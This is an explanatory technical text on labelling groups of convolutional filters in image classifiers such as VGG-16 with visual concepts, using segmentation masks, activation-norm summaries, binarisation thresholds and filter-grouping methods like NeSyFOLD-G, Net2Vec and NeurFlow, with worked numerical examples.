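# Linking groups of convolutional filters to visual concepts with segmentation masks and statistical tests

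## Filters, activation maps and labelled image regions

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that passes a picture through a stack of layers to produce an answer such as "bedroom" or "bathroom". Most of the layers consist of filters, small sets of learned weights that each respond to one local pattern. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are right, but it doesn't name the patterns. To name them, researchers run the trained network on images in which people have outlined the beds, lamps and walls, and check which filters respond to which outlined regions. In *FICNN*, a survey of such methods, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) call this interpretation, which means finding out what a model has encoded. They distinguish it from explanation, which accounts for the model's answer for a single image.

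### From pixels to activation maps

Much of the labelling work uses VGG-16, which makes it a convenient example. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built it and its relatives from filters of only 3 × 3 pixels. The input is a 224 × 224 pixel image with three numbers (red, green, blue) for each pixel. A first-layer filter covers a 3 × 3 patch in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. A constant term, the bias, brings the total to 28 parameters, the figure given in an appendix to *Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation* (2024).

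At each position the network multiplies the 27 input numbers by the 27 weights, adds up the products and the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the sum. The totals form a grid, the filter's activation map. For filter k, with weights w, bias b and input X:

A_k(y, x) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(c, u, v) · X(c, y + u, x + v))

The sum runs over every input channel c and over offsets u and v of −1, 0 and 1.

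Suppose a 3 × 3 filter on a greyscale image has +1 down its left column, 0 down the middle, −1 down the right and no bias. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the output is 0. Where brightness drops from 0.9 in the left column to 0.2 in the right, the output is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.1. The mirror-image edge gives −2.1, which rectification sets to 0. The filter responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the left, anywhere in the image.

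Later layers do the same to the maps from the previous layer. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 maps, and each second-layer filter covers a 3 × 3 patch across all 64. Between blocks of layers, a pooling step keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, which halves the maps' width and height. Four such steps shrink the maps from 224 × 224 to 14 × 14. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 512 weights and a bias, for a total of 2,359,808 parameters. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) lists the same total in its layer table. For every image, each of the 512 filters produces a map of 196 numbers.

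(The literature has several words for these things. Papers on rule extraction usually write "kernel" for filter and "feature map" for activation map; papers on single neurons write "unit".)

### Why the late layers

The receptive field of a cell in an activation map is the part of the input image that can affect the cell's value. In VGG-16, it grows with every convolution and pooling step, from 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer to 196 × 196 pixels, most of the image, in the last convolutional layer. A receptive field has to be fairly large to cover a whole object such as a bed.

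A unit's effective receptive field is much smaller than its theoretical one. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured it in AlexNet, an older and shallower network than VGG-16. They covered an 11 × 11 patch of an image, recorded how much a unit's response changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions per image. In the last pooling layer, the theoretical field was 195 pixels across and the measured one about 72. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives a mathematical reason: influence within the field approaches a bell curve, so pixels near the edge have little effect. Even so, 72 pixels is much wider than the 16-pixel spacing between neighbouring cells in VGG-16's last maps, so a researcher can use a strong cell to locate a pattern only roughly.

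Filters also respond to different features at different depths. *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features* (2021) describes a first-layer filter that responds purely to green, although the regions where it was active in the original photograph also contained other colours. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared all five convolutional layers of AlexNet with a large set of labelled images. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and most object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. Zhou and colleagues had already found the same change with depth by asking crowd workers to name the common theme in the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly.

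Their network was trained only to name scenes, without object labels. It seems to have acquired object detectors because objects help distinguish scenes. The number of units per object class correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best clue to a scene, but only at 0.54 with how common the object was. However, 115 of the 256 units in the last pooling layer detected no object, so labelling a late layer will probably leave many filters that no object name fits.

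### Masks and kinds of label

A segmentation mask labels every pixel of an image with the object or part it belongs to. Much of this work uses masks from ADE20K, a collection of hand-annotated scenes. The grid below is a mask of an invented bedroom, coarsened so that each letter stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

```
W W W W N N W
W W W W N N W      W  wall
L W B B B W W      N  window
T B B B B B W      L  lamp
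T B B B B B F      T  bedside table
F B B B B B F      B  bed
F F F F F F F      F  floor
```

Counting the letters in the mask gives one row of a concept table. The bed fills 18 of 49 blocks, a share of 0.37; the wall has 0.29, the floor 0.20, the window 0.08, the table 0.04 and the lamp 0.02. Every concept absent from the picture, such as a bathtub, gets a zero. A simpler version of the table records only whether each concept is present, so the lamp counts as much as the bed.

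A block may need more than one label. The top row of B's might be a headboard, which is a part of the bed, and it might be wooden, which is a material. The whole picture is a bedroom, which is a scene. Broden, the dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled, therefore allows several labels per pixel. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden has 584 object labels, 234 parts, 32 materials, 468 scenes, 47 textures and 11 colours. Its scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so a filter can be associated with "bedroom" across images, but there is no bedroom outline within an image to compare with the filter's activation map.

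The list of labels also limits which concepts can be linked to filters. Padalkar and Gupta (2023), in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, obtained the label "wall" for filters that helped identify bathrooms. They suspect that the filters respond to tiles. The masks had no label for tiles, and "wall" was the nearest available.

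### The matching task

The other half of the data is an activation table. It has one row per image and one column per filter group, a set of filters in one layer that researchers treat as a single unit because they respond alike. Each entry is a single number that summarises the group's activation maps for that image. With both tables over the same images, the task is to find which columns go together and how far to trust the match. A miniature case, again with invented numbers:

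| Image | Group A | Group B | Bed share | Bathtub share | Wall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom 1 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Bedroom 2 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Bathroom 1 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Bathroom 2 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Group A's activity coincides with beds, though something in the second bathroom also activates it, perhaps a pile of towels. Group B's activity coincides with bathtubs, but it coincides equally well with bathrooms, and so with taps, tiles and everything else that bathrooms contain. More images would help only if some of them showed a bathtub without these other things, or these things without a bathtub. Testing many filters and concepts also produces chance matches. Bau and colleagues compared each unit with 1,197 concepts, which for 512 filters would mean more than 600,000 pairs, and some of those will match well by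 luck.

### Why a single filter is often the wrong unit

The simplest activation table has one column per filter. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) used this layout and assumed one concept per filter, though they acknowledged that the real relation may be many-to-many.

There is good evidence that a single unit can respond to more than one concept. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Bau and colleagues found one unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Horses and dogs might share a real visual pattern, four legs and fur, but the second pairing is harder to explain this way. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) attribute such mixtures to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, so one neuron represents several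 unrelated features. Several units can also respond to the same concept. Zhou and colleagues counted 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps in a single layer.

Grouping filters solves only part of this problem. If several filters respond to the same thing in the same places, their average is a steadier signal than any one of them. But the six lamp units each responded to a particular type of lamp, so a method that groups filters by similar responses could well leave "lamp" spread over several groups. Grouping also does not separate mixed concepts. One of Padalkar and Gupta's groups was labelled both "cabinet" and "wall", and they could not tell whether it responded to each separately or to places where the two meet.

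An experiment by Bau and colleagues also gives a reason not to abandon single filters too quickly. They applied a random rotation to the 256 filter outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a blend of all the old ones. The rotated layer carried the same information, but its units matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. Individual filters are therefore more than an arbitrary set of coordinates. A group should combine filters that already resemble one another, because arbitrary mixing destroys the matches that the method is meant to find.

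### What a label can claim

Suppose a group of filters is labelled "bed". The label succeeds if someone who knows only that word can predict, for new images, when the group will be active and roughly where. Readers can easily mistake the label for a claim of association, selectivity or use. Association means that the group responds more, on average, when a bed is present. Selectivity means that it responds to nothing else. Use means that the network's answer depends on the group's response. Association is the weakest of these three claims and the easiest to show, and it can hold without the other two.

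Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, show that a neuron can be associated with a concept without being selective for it. One neuron in a late, fully connected layer of AlexNet looked like a detector of Monarch butterflies because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed one. But its activation was exactly zero for 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images in the dataset that the network had classified correctly. When the researchers lowered the activation threshold to best balance hits against false alarms, more than 99 per cent of the images above it showed something other than a Monarch.

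That last figure makes the neuron look worse than it is. Only about one image in 580 showed a monarch, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits. At that threshold, the neuron's hit rate and correct-rejection rate averaged 91 per cent, and it would do rather well on a set with equal numbers of monarchs and other images. Even so, the neuron being active doesn't reliably mean that the image contains a monarch.

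Gale and colleagues also tested the three units that Network Dissection had ranked highest for "bus" in three networks. All three responded more to buses on average, but none reached the 75 per cent precision among top images that Zhou and colleagues had required. This test was somewhat harsh because each photograph had only one class label, so a bus in the background of a picture of something else counted as an error. Masks that label every object would remove that ambiguity.

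Whether a network uses a concept is a separate question from whether its filters respond to it. Zhou and colleagues deleted regions from images, least important first, for as long as the network still named the scene correctly. In bedroom images, the bed remained 87 per cent of the time, the wall 28 per cent and the window 21 per cent. So the network relies on beds to recognise bedrooms, but the experiment doesn't show which filters carry that information. Removing units from the network tests this more directly, and the two studies that Gale and colleagues cite found different results. In one, deleting the most selective units tended to reduce performance on the matching categories more than on others; in the other, highly selective units were not especially important to performance. Sawant and Krejčí raise the same problem about classifiers trained on a layer's activations, which can detect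 that information is present without showing how the network uses it.

### Two lines of work

Some researchers label single neurons. Zhou and colleagues relied on human judgement to choose the labels, and Bau and colleagues instead used segmentation masks and a spatial overlap score. Later researchers added statistical tests.

The other line of work extracts logical rules. Townsend and colleagues reduced each filter's response to active or inactive, fitted rules to these binary values and named the filters by eye. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) automated the naming with ADE20K masks in *NeSyFOLD*, and Padalkar and Gupta extended an earlier version of that system from single filters to groups.

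The combination of filter groups, one number per image and labels from masks is therefore already published. Testing those numbers against a concept table, with effect sizes and corrections for the many pairs compared, adds standard statistics to the published method. Evidence that the method works does not necessarily apply to these additions.

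## Reducing each filter's response to one number per image

Each filter in VGG-16's last convolutional layer produces a map of 196 numbers per image, but an activation table holds only one per filter for each image. Several formulas reduce the map to a single number, and they can give different answers about which of two images a filter responds to more.

### Four summaries of a map

Here are two invented activation maps from the same filter. One has a single strong peak and the other a weak response everywhere.

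```
Peaked map      Flat map
0  0  0         2  2  2
0  8  0         2  2  2
0  0  0         2  2  2
```

For a map with n cells and values a, the four common summaries are:

| Summary | Formula | Peaked map | Flat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Σ abs(a) | 8 | 18 |
| L2 norm | √(Σ a²) | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | (Σ a) / n | 0.89 | 2 |
| Maximum | max(a) | 8 | 2 |

The flat map scores higher than the peaked map under the L1 norm and the mean, but lower under the L2 norm and the maximum. After rectification no cell is negative, so the L1 norm equals the mean times the number of cells, n, and the two measures rank images identically if the maps have the same size. The square of the L2 norm equals n × (mean² + variance), so the L2 norm grows with both the amount of response and how unevenly it is spread.

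The formulas diverge further on larger maps. On a 14 × 14 map, a single active cell must be 196 times as strong as each cell of a uniform response to give the same value under the L1 norm, 14 times as strong under the L2 norm, and equally strong under the maximum. A lamp in the corner of a bedroom probably produces a response concentrated mostly in one place, and a papered wall a nearly uniform one. The L1 norm therefore favours large surfaces, while the maximum favours small objects.

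Townsend and colleagues chose the L1 norm for ERIC because it gave higher fidelity than the L2 norm in preliminary experiments, meaning that the extracted rules agreed with the network on more images. Padalkar and colleagues use the L2 norm in NeSyFOLD. The difference between the two choices is reduced because ERIC takes the norm after any pooling step that follows the layer. Pooling over 2 × 2 squares leaves a lone peak intact but removes three of every four cells in a uniform area, cutting its L1 norm to a quarter.

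Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) provide some evidence of how much the choice of summary matters. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, they summarised each filter's map in several ways, then clustered images with similar profiles across a whole layer. In an early layer of Inception V3, the maximum put pictures with an artificial white background in the same cluster as pictures that merely contained something white. The mean separated the white-background pictures but split them into three clusters, while the mean and standard deviation together put most of them in one. This makes sense because the standard deviation distinguishes a strong response in a few places from a weak one in many, but using both requires two numbers per filter. The researchers judged the clusters largely by eye.

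A larger comparison, in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), found almost no difference between the mean and the maximum. The researchers used each in turn to choose the images that activated a neuron most, then labelled the neuron from those images. They scored each label by how strongly the neuron responded to synthetic pictures of the labelled concept. The mean scored 0.542 and the maximum 0.537, with standard errors of about 0.03. On VGG networks, however, the labels became worse under the maximum as the researchers used more images per neuron. The maximum also did poorly in every test in *Deep Aggregation of Regional Convolutional Activations for Content Based Image Retrieval* (2019), where pooled responses serve as a search key. For a late VGG-16 layer, the L1 or L2 norm looks like the safer default, and a label is more trustworthy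 if it stays the same under both.

### What the number leaves out, and what gets into it

All four summaries discard location. Shuffling the cells of a map doesn't change its norm, mean or maximum. Bäuerle and colleagues see this as an advantage, since an animal is still an animal wherever it appears in the picture. But you can't tell from a norm whether the filter responded to the bed or to the window behind it, so a researcher who wants to compare responses with masks has to keep the maps as well as the table.

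Object size, however, can affect the number. If a bed covers four times as many cells in one photograph as in another, at the same strength per cell, the L1 norm and the mean quadruple, the L2 norm doubles and the maximum stays the same. A filter's L1 norms across images therefore reflect both whether a bed is present and how large it is. This helps when the norms are compared with a concept's share of the image, but interferes when they are compared with its presence alone.

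*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) points out that convolutional networks don't respond predictably to a change of scale, and that changing the crop size also shifts the activation statistics, especially after global pooling. All images in a table, including the annotated ones, should therefore go through the same resizing and cropping.

Image contrast could have a similar effect. In a network without bias terms, halving every input value would halve every activation map and all four summaries. VGG-16 has biases, so this holds only approximately. For *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018), researchers showed eight networks the same image at eleven contrast levels and measured every filter in the first five convolutional layers. In networks with more than one convolutional layer before the first pooling step, such as VGG-16, the layer just before that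 step was by far the most sensitive to contrast. They concluded that this layer absorbs most of the variation before it reaches later layers. If so, contrast should be less of a problem when labeling late layers, but this is inferred from early layers, and a follow-up, *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019), suggests that the finding may be inconclusive. Correlating each column with the images' contrast is a direct check that takes little computation, and any strong correlation is a rival explanation for the group's label.

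### When to rescale columns

Filters also differ in scale. One may range from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10. Bäuerle and colleagues note that this difference is a poor guide to the filters' importance, because the next layer's weights can shrink or enlarge either one's values. They divide each filter's values by its largest absolute value over all images. This keeps zero, which means that the filter did not respond, at zero. The more familiar z-score, which subtracts the filter's mean and divides by its standard deviation, moves it. Filters that never respond have to be removed before the division, since their largest value is zero. One extreme image can also push a filter's scaled values for the other images toward zero.

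Rescaling a column does not affect comparisons within it. If group A's norms are higher for images with beds than for images without, they remain higher after division by any positive constant. Rescaling does affect comparisons between columns. In *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, Ferreira takes the mean of each activation map and keeps the ten highest neurons for each image, with no threshold per column. A neuron with a naturally large range can then make the top ten for almost any image. The same problem arises inside a group, because the group's norm is the average of its filters' norms, and a filter that ranges up to 10 will influence that average much more than one that ranges up to 1.

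### From norms to active and inactive

Rules such as "bedroom if bed and not bathtub" need true-or-false inputs, so both rule-extraction systems turn each column into zeros and ones. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run all training images through the network and record the norm for each filter or group.
2. Compute a threshold for each column from those norms.
3. Mark the filter or group active for an image if its norm is above the threshold, and inactive otherwise.

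ERIC's threshold is the column's mean. (It writes −1 for inactive, which changes nothing here.) NeSyFOLD uses

θ = α × mean + γ × standard deviation

and Padalkar and Gupta apply the same formula to group norms, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.7 on every dataset. It is still in use: Sawant and Krejčí describe this threshold in their 2026 review. New images get the threshold from the training set, so the meaning of "active" doesn't change between training and testing.

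Suppose a group has these norms on ten images: 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 18 and 30. The mean is 10 and the population standard deviation is 8. The NeSyFOLD threshold is 0.6 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 11.6, so two images are active. A threshold at the mean, as in ERIC, would add a third, the image with a norm of 11.

With these values of α and γ, NeSyFOLD's threshold is above a group's mean norm only if the standard deviation is more than 0.57 times the mean. If the norms vary less than that, the threshold is below the mean. For example, a group with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a threshold of 7.4, which is 1.3 standard deviations below its mean. If its norms are normally distributed, the group will be active for about 90 per cent of images.

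Multiplying every norm in a column by ten also multiplies the threshold by ten, but adding a constant to every norm does not raise the threshold by the same constant. Converting the columns to z-scores before applying 0.6 and 0.7 therefore gives a different rule, because the mean becomes zero and the first term vanishes. In the example, this would raise the threshold from 11.6 to 15.6 in the original units.

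The threshold also depends on the mix of images. If a group has a norm of 12 for every bedroom and 2 for every bathroom, the threshold is 7.7 with equal numbers of each. If only a tenth of the images are bedrooms, it drops to 3.9, and a new image with a norm of 5 changes from inactive to active even though the network has not changed.

### Signs of a bad threshold

Let the images with norms of 18 and 30 show beds, and those with norms of 9, 10, 11 and 18 show lamps. With α fixed at 0.6, changing γ gives:

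| γ | Threshold | Active images | Active, with a bed | Active, with a lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 9.2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 10.8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 11.6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 14.0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 18.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who names the group after the most common concept among its active images would call it "lamp" at γ = 0.4 and "bed" at γ = 0.7. Neither name is very reliable. Any threshold in the gap between norms of 11 and 18 gives the same column, but the default of 11.6 is barely inside that gap. With thousands of images there may be no gap, so it is worth recomputing the labels at several values of γ and setting aside any that change when γ changes slightly.

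A column that is almost always active is another bad sign. If a group is active for 980 of 1,000 images, only 20 inactive images remain for comparison, and a concept that appears in 5 per cent of images would turn up in about one of them by chance. Almost no association could be established from so few images. A column that is almost never active leaves too few active images, but its threshold may be fine, because a group that responds to bathtubs should be inactive for most pictures of houses. The continuous norms can help to check this. A few norms far above the rest suggest a rare concept, while norms that vary smoothly, with the threshold near the top of their range, suggest a poor threshold.

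Sometimes a whole table yields no usable rules. On a set of ten indoor scenes, this happened to NeSyFOLD's rule learner in two of five runs with single filters and in one of five with groups. Padalkar and Gupta attribute this to information lost in binarisation, and they expect the loss to grow with the number of classes because more filters must be binarised.

### Binary or continuous columns

Binarising gives norms of 18 and 30 the same value but separates norms of 11 and 12, which fall on either side of the threshold. However, it makes the column easy to read, prevents a single outlier image from dominating the comparison once the threshold is set, and gives the rule learner the binary input it needs.

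The loss of accuracy from binarisation is harder to quantify. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) call binarisation after training the root cause of the rules' loss of accuracy in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*. They therefore train the network so that its norms are already nearly binary. They subtract the threshold from each norm, pass the result through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and penalise the network for values far from a target of 0 or 1. The average accuracy gap between the rules and the network fell from 12 percentage points to 2 or 3, depending on the training strategy. But the same training also ties a handful of filters to each class, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of binarisation. It also produces a different network, so it doesn't help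 someone who wants to understand the one they already have.

Even without the retraining, the sigmoid is useful as a softer cutoff. With a threshold of 11.6, a norm of 10 becomes 0.17, 11 becomes 0.35 and 18 becomes 0.998, so borderline images can be told apart from clear ones. The threshold must still be subtracted, because norms are never negative and the sigmoid of a non-negative number is at least 0.5, so otherwise no filter could come out as inactive. When the researchers left out the subtraction, the rules' average accuracy dropped from 87 to 61 per cent. The softness of the cutoff also depends on the column's scale, so for an existing network it would be sensible to divide by the standard deviation first.

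Another compromise is to use several thresholds, which *Supervised Hebbian learning in Deep Counterstream Associative Networks* (2026) proposes for turning image pixels into binary patterns with less loss. For group norms, thresholds of 6, 11.6 and 18 would give three columns, so a norm of 11 would become 1, 0, 0 and a norm of 30 would become 1, 1, 1. There would then be three times as many columns to test against every concept as with a single threshold.

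Researchers have little reason to convert the continuous norms to binary values for labelling. Statistical tests can use the norms directly, and a researcher can always make this irreversible conversion later.

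## Deciding which filters belong together

A researcher has to decide which of the layer's filters form a group before building an activation table with one column per group. Padalkar and Gupta compare activation maps and group filters that respond in the same places on the same images. Their system, NeSyFOLD-G, needs no concept labels for this step and leaves the network unchanged.

### The NeSyFOLD-G algorithm

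For each filter k in the last convolutional layer, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Rank the training images by the L2 norm of k's activation map and keep the top ten.
2. On each of these images, compute the cosine similarity between k's map and every other filter's map.
3. Average each filter's ten similarities.
4. Put every filter whose average exceeds a threshold into k's group, together with k itself.

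If a and b are two maps written out as lists of cell values, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Rectified maps have no negative values, so the result ranges from 0, when no cell is active in both maps, to 1, when the maps have the same pattern, even if their strengths differ. The formula is undefined for a silent filter, whose map is all zeros, and it makes sense to count that case as 0. The user sets the threshold, and Padalkar and Gupta used 0.8 for their labelled rule sets.

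The group norm for an image is the mean of the members' L2 norms.

### Three filters worked by hand

This example uses three invented filters, P, Q and R, with maps of only four cells, and each filter's top two images instead of its top ten.

| Image | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom 1 | 4 3 0 0 | 3 4 0 0 | 0 0 2 0 |
| Bedroom 2 | 0 4 3 0 | 0 3 4 0 | 0 0 2 0 |
| Living room 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 6 8 0 | 0 8 6 0 |
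| Living room 2 | 1 0 0 0 | 6 8 0 0 | 8 6 0 0 |

P's norm is 5 for each bedroom and 1 for each living room, so its top images are the bedrooms. P's similarity to Q in bedroom 1 is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and it is the same in bedroom 2. P's similarity to R is 0 in one bedroom and 0.6 in the other, an average of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.8, Q joins P's group and R does not.

Q and R both have their highest norms in the living rooms, so the algorithm compares the filters there instead:

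| Group built around | Similarity of P | Similarity of Q | Similarity of R | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.96 | 0.30 | P, Q |
| Q | 0.30 | 1 | 0.96 | Q, R |
| R | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1 | Q, R |

Averaging the members' norms gives the columns of the activation table, shown here next to P's own norm:

| Image | P alone | P's group | Q's group | R's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
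| Bedroom 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Living room 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Living room 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |

P alone separates bedrooms from living rooms very well, but the average norm of its group is slightly higher for living rooms, because the algorithm chooses the group's members using P's best images and then averages their norms over all images. Q responds in the same places as P in bedrooms but responds twice as strongly to something in living rooms. The two filters easily passed the similarity test, even though their norms have a correlation of −1 across the four images.

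The example is deliberately extreme, and it's unclear how common the problem is in real layers. One safeguard, which takes little compute but isn't part of the published algorithm, is to correlate each member's norm with that of the filter at the centre of the group over all images, and drop any filter whose norm doesn't rise and fall with the central one.

### Overlapping groups and correlated columns

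The algorithm builds a group around every filter, so a layer of 512 filters gives 512 groups. The groups can overlap, as in the example, where Q belongs to all three. Membership isn't always mutual, since Q is in P's group but P isn't in Q's. Two groups can also have the same members, as Q's and R's do, in which case the table contains the same column twice.

A rule learner can cope with overlapping groups because it keeps only the few most useful columns. But the 512 columns are not 512 independent pieces of evidence. If all the filters' norms are uncorrelated and equally variable, two groups with m₁ and m₂ members, s of them shared, have group norms that correlate at s / √(m₁m₂). Two groups of five that share four members would correlate at 0.8. The real correlation will often be higher because the algorithm groups similar filters. These correlations matter when testing many columns at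 once.

One remedy is to keep a pair together only if each filter is in the other's group. Another is to divide the layer into groups that don't overlap. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) does this with spectral clustering, which splits items so that similarities across the boundaries are small relative to each cluster's total similarity. It compares filters over all training images, rather than ten, and uses five groups for most datasets and 16 for a dataset of faces. The clustering is part of a training method, but a researcher could also apply it to a finished network. Separate groups are easier to test and count, but overlapping groups are better for a filter with two meanings, because it can belong to a group for each.

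The similarity measure also influences which filters are grouped together. If two filters are each evenly active over the same number of cells, their cosine similarity is the share of those cells that they have in common, so a threshold of 0.8 requires them to share more than four cells in five. A filter for pillows and one for headboards would probably fail this test, although both respond to beds.

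Cosine similarity can also overstate how alike two filters are. A filter that responds equally everywhere has a cosine similarity of √(m/n) with one that is evenly active in only m of n cells. On a 14 × 14 map, this exceeds 0.8 once m reaches 126 cells, or 64 per cent of the map. A filter with a weak, uniform response could therefore join the group of almost any filter that responds to large expanses of wall. Shen and colleagues use Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each filter's average map over all images, so a response that never changes contributes nothing.

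### Learning a weight for every filter

A group norm gives equal weight to each member and none to the other filters. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, instead learn a separate weight for every filter in the layer, once for each concept. To predict whether an image contains a concept, they compute

f(x) = σ(b + Σ wₖ · meanₖ(x))

where meanₖ(x) is the mean of filter k's activation map, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid. A negative weight means that the filter's activity counts against the concept, which an average of norms can't express. To predict where the concept lies, they mark the cells in each filter's top 0.5 per cent of activations, then combine these binary maps with another set of weights.

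Fong and Vedaldi compared these combinations with the best single filter, using Broden's images and mainly AlexNet. They scored predicted regions by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the prediction and the mask divided by the total area they cover. In the fifth convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 75.7 per cent of 682 concepts when predicting regions, and for 88.1 per cent of 1,189 concepts when predicting presence. In *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, they report gains of up to 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy for individual concepts.

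These results are good evidence that information about a concept is usually spread over several filters, but weaker evidence that those filters respond to similar things. The learned weights can combine filters that respond to different things, such as wheels and windscreens for a car.

The useful number of filters depends on the task and the concept. Fong and Vedaldi ranked filters by the size of their weights, kept the top F and retrained. When predicting whether a concept was present, performance stopped improving by F = 50 for most kinds of concept, and was near its best for scenes at about 15. When predicting a concept's region, performance peaked at eight filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Among individual objects, aeroplanes and sofas benefited from more filters, birds and cows did best with a few, and the score for television monitors dropped sharply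 after an early peak.

Overfitting seems to explain most of the cases in which the combination performed worse than a single filter. In the presence task, 103 of the 133 such concepts had no more than 20 positive training images. In the region task, many such concepts filled about 1 per cent of the image or less. A researcher with only 15 labelled examples of bathtubs is probably better off using one filter, or a group formed without labels, than learning 512 weights.

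The experiments also give a reason to distrust top-ten lists. For the filter that best matched trains, 26 images without trains produced a higher peak activation than any image with one, so someone who looked only at the ten strongest images would have found no trains. NeSyFOLD-G ranks images by norm instead of peak activation, so its lists would differ, but it too relies on the images with the highest values for each filter. In a two-class task with 4,000 training images per class, the top ten are one in every 800 images.

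Learned weights suit a researcher who already has a concept in mind and wants to know how well the layer represents it. They don't produce groups that can be labelled later, because the label determines the weights. The researcher also has to test the weights on different images from those used to learn them, as Fong and Vedaldi did, or the association will look stronger than it is.

### Starting from the network's answer

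The next two methods start with the class the network predicts and look for the filters that contribute to it. They are better than similarity alone for explaining a particular prediction, because two filters may respond alike without affecting it.

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, start from the output neuron for a class and work backwards through the layers. For each target neuron, they find the 50 image patches that activate it most. They then score the neurons in the layer below with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much of the target's response each input accounts for, and keep the top 16. (In a convolutional layer, their "neuron" is a whole filter.) Only then do they form groups:

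1. For each chosen neuron, collect its own 50 strongest patches and cluster them by the layer's average responses. A neuron that responds to horses and jets should get two clusters.
2. Cluster these clusters across all the chosen neurons.
3. Put two neurons in the same group if each has a cluster in the same larger cluster.

A neuron with two meanings can therefore be in a horse group with some neurons and a jet group with others. NeSyFOLD-G has no comparable step and averages the similarities over all ten images. If five show horses and five show jets, a filter that matches perfectly on the horses but not at all on the jets scores 0.5 and is left out.

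The tests of NeurFlow mostly evaluate how it chooses neurons, not how it groups them. For each of 50 target neurons, Cao and colleagues compared the chosen neurons with 100 random sets of the same size. Removing the chosen set generally changed the target's strongest patches more, and the few random sets with a larger effect exceeded it by a negligible margin. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, silencing the chosen neurons reduced accuracy to nearly zero, whereas silencing as many random ones had little effect. When the researchers varied the number of patches from 30 to 190, on average at least 14 of the 16 chosen neurons stayed the same.

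The evidence for the groups themselves is mainly examples. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, Cao and colleagues found groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees among the neurons that contributed to the answer "bee". Most of the pictures the network had misclassified as bees scored highly for petals and green backgrounds, and silencing those groups changed the answer.

NeurFlow also uses a different formula for group activity. It divides each neuron's activation by its maximum over the dataset and takes the geometric mean, so one inactive member can pull the score close to zero. If four members are at 0.9 and a fifth is at 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.72 and the geometric mean is 0.37. Applied to the norms of P and Q above, the formula gives 0.71 for bedrooms and 0.45 for living rooms, which restores P's preference. Much of this effect comes from dividing by the maximum, since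 an ordinary mean of the scaled norms gives 0.75 and 0.60. The disadvantage is that a single badly chosen member can sharply lower the group's score, so Cao and colleagues use only the five neurons nearest the group's centre.

Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, treat the problem like an analysis of shopping baskets. A heatmap method called Grad-CAM shows which regions of an image contributed to the predicted class, and the researchers cut patches from those regions. For each patch they list the filters with the highest total activation. In an illustration from the paper, three patches of Siberian huskies have these lists:

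```
92  100  274  288  300
50   60   92  274  288
92  274  280  288  500
```

Filters 92, 274 and 288 occur in all three patches, so they form a frequent set. The researchers keep sets that occur in at least half of a class's patches, then turn them into rules such as "92, 274 and 288 imply husky".

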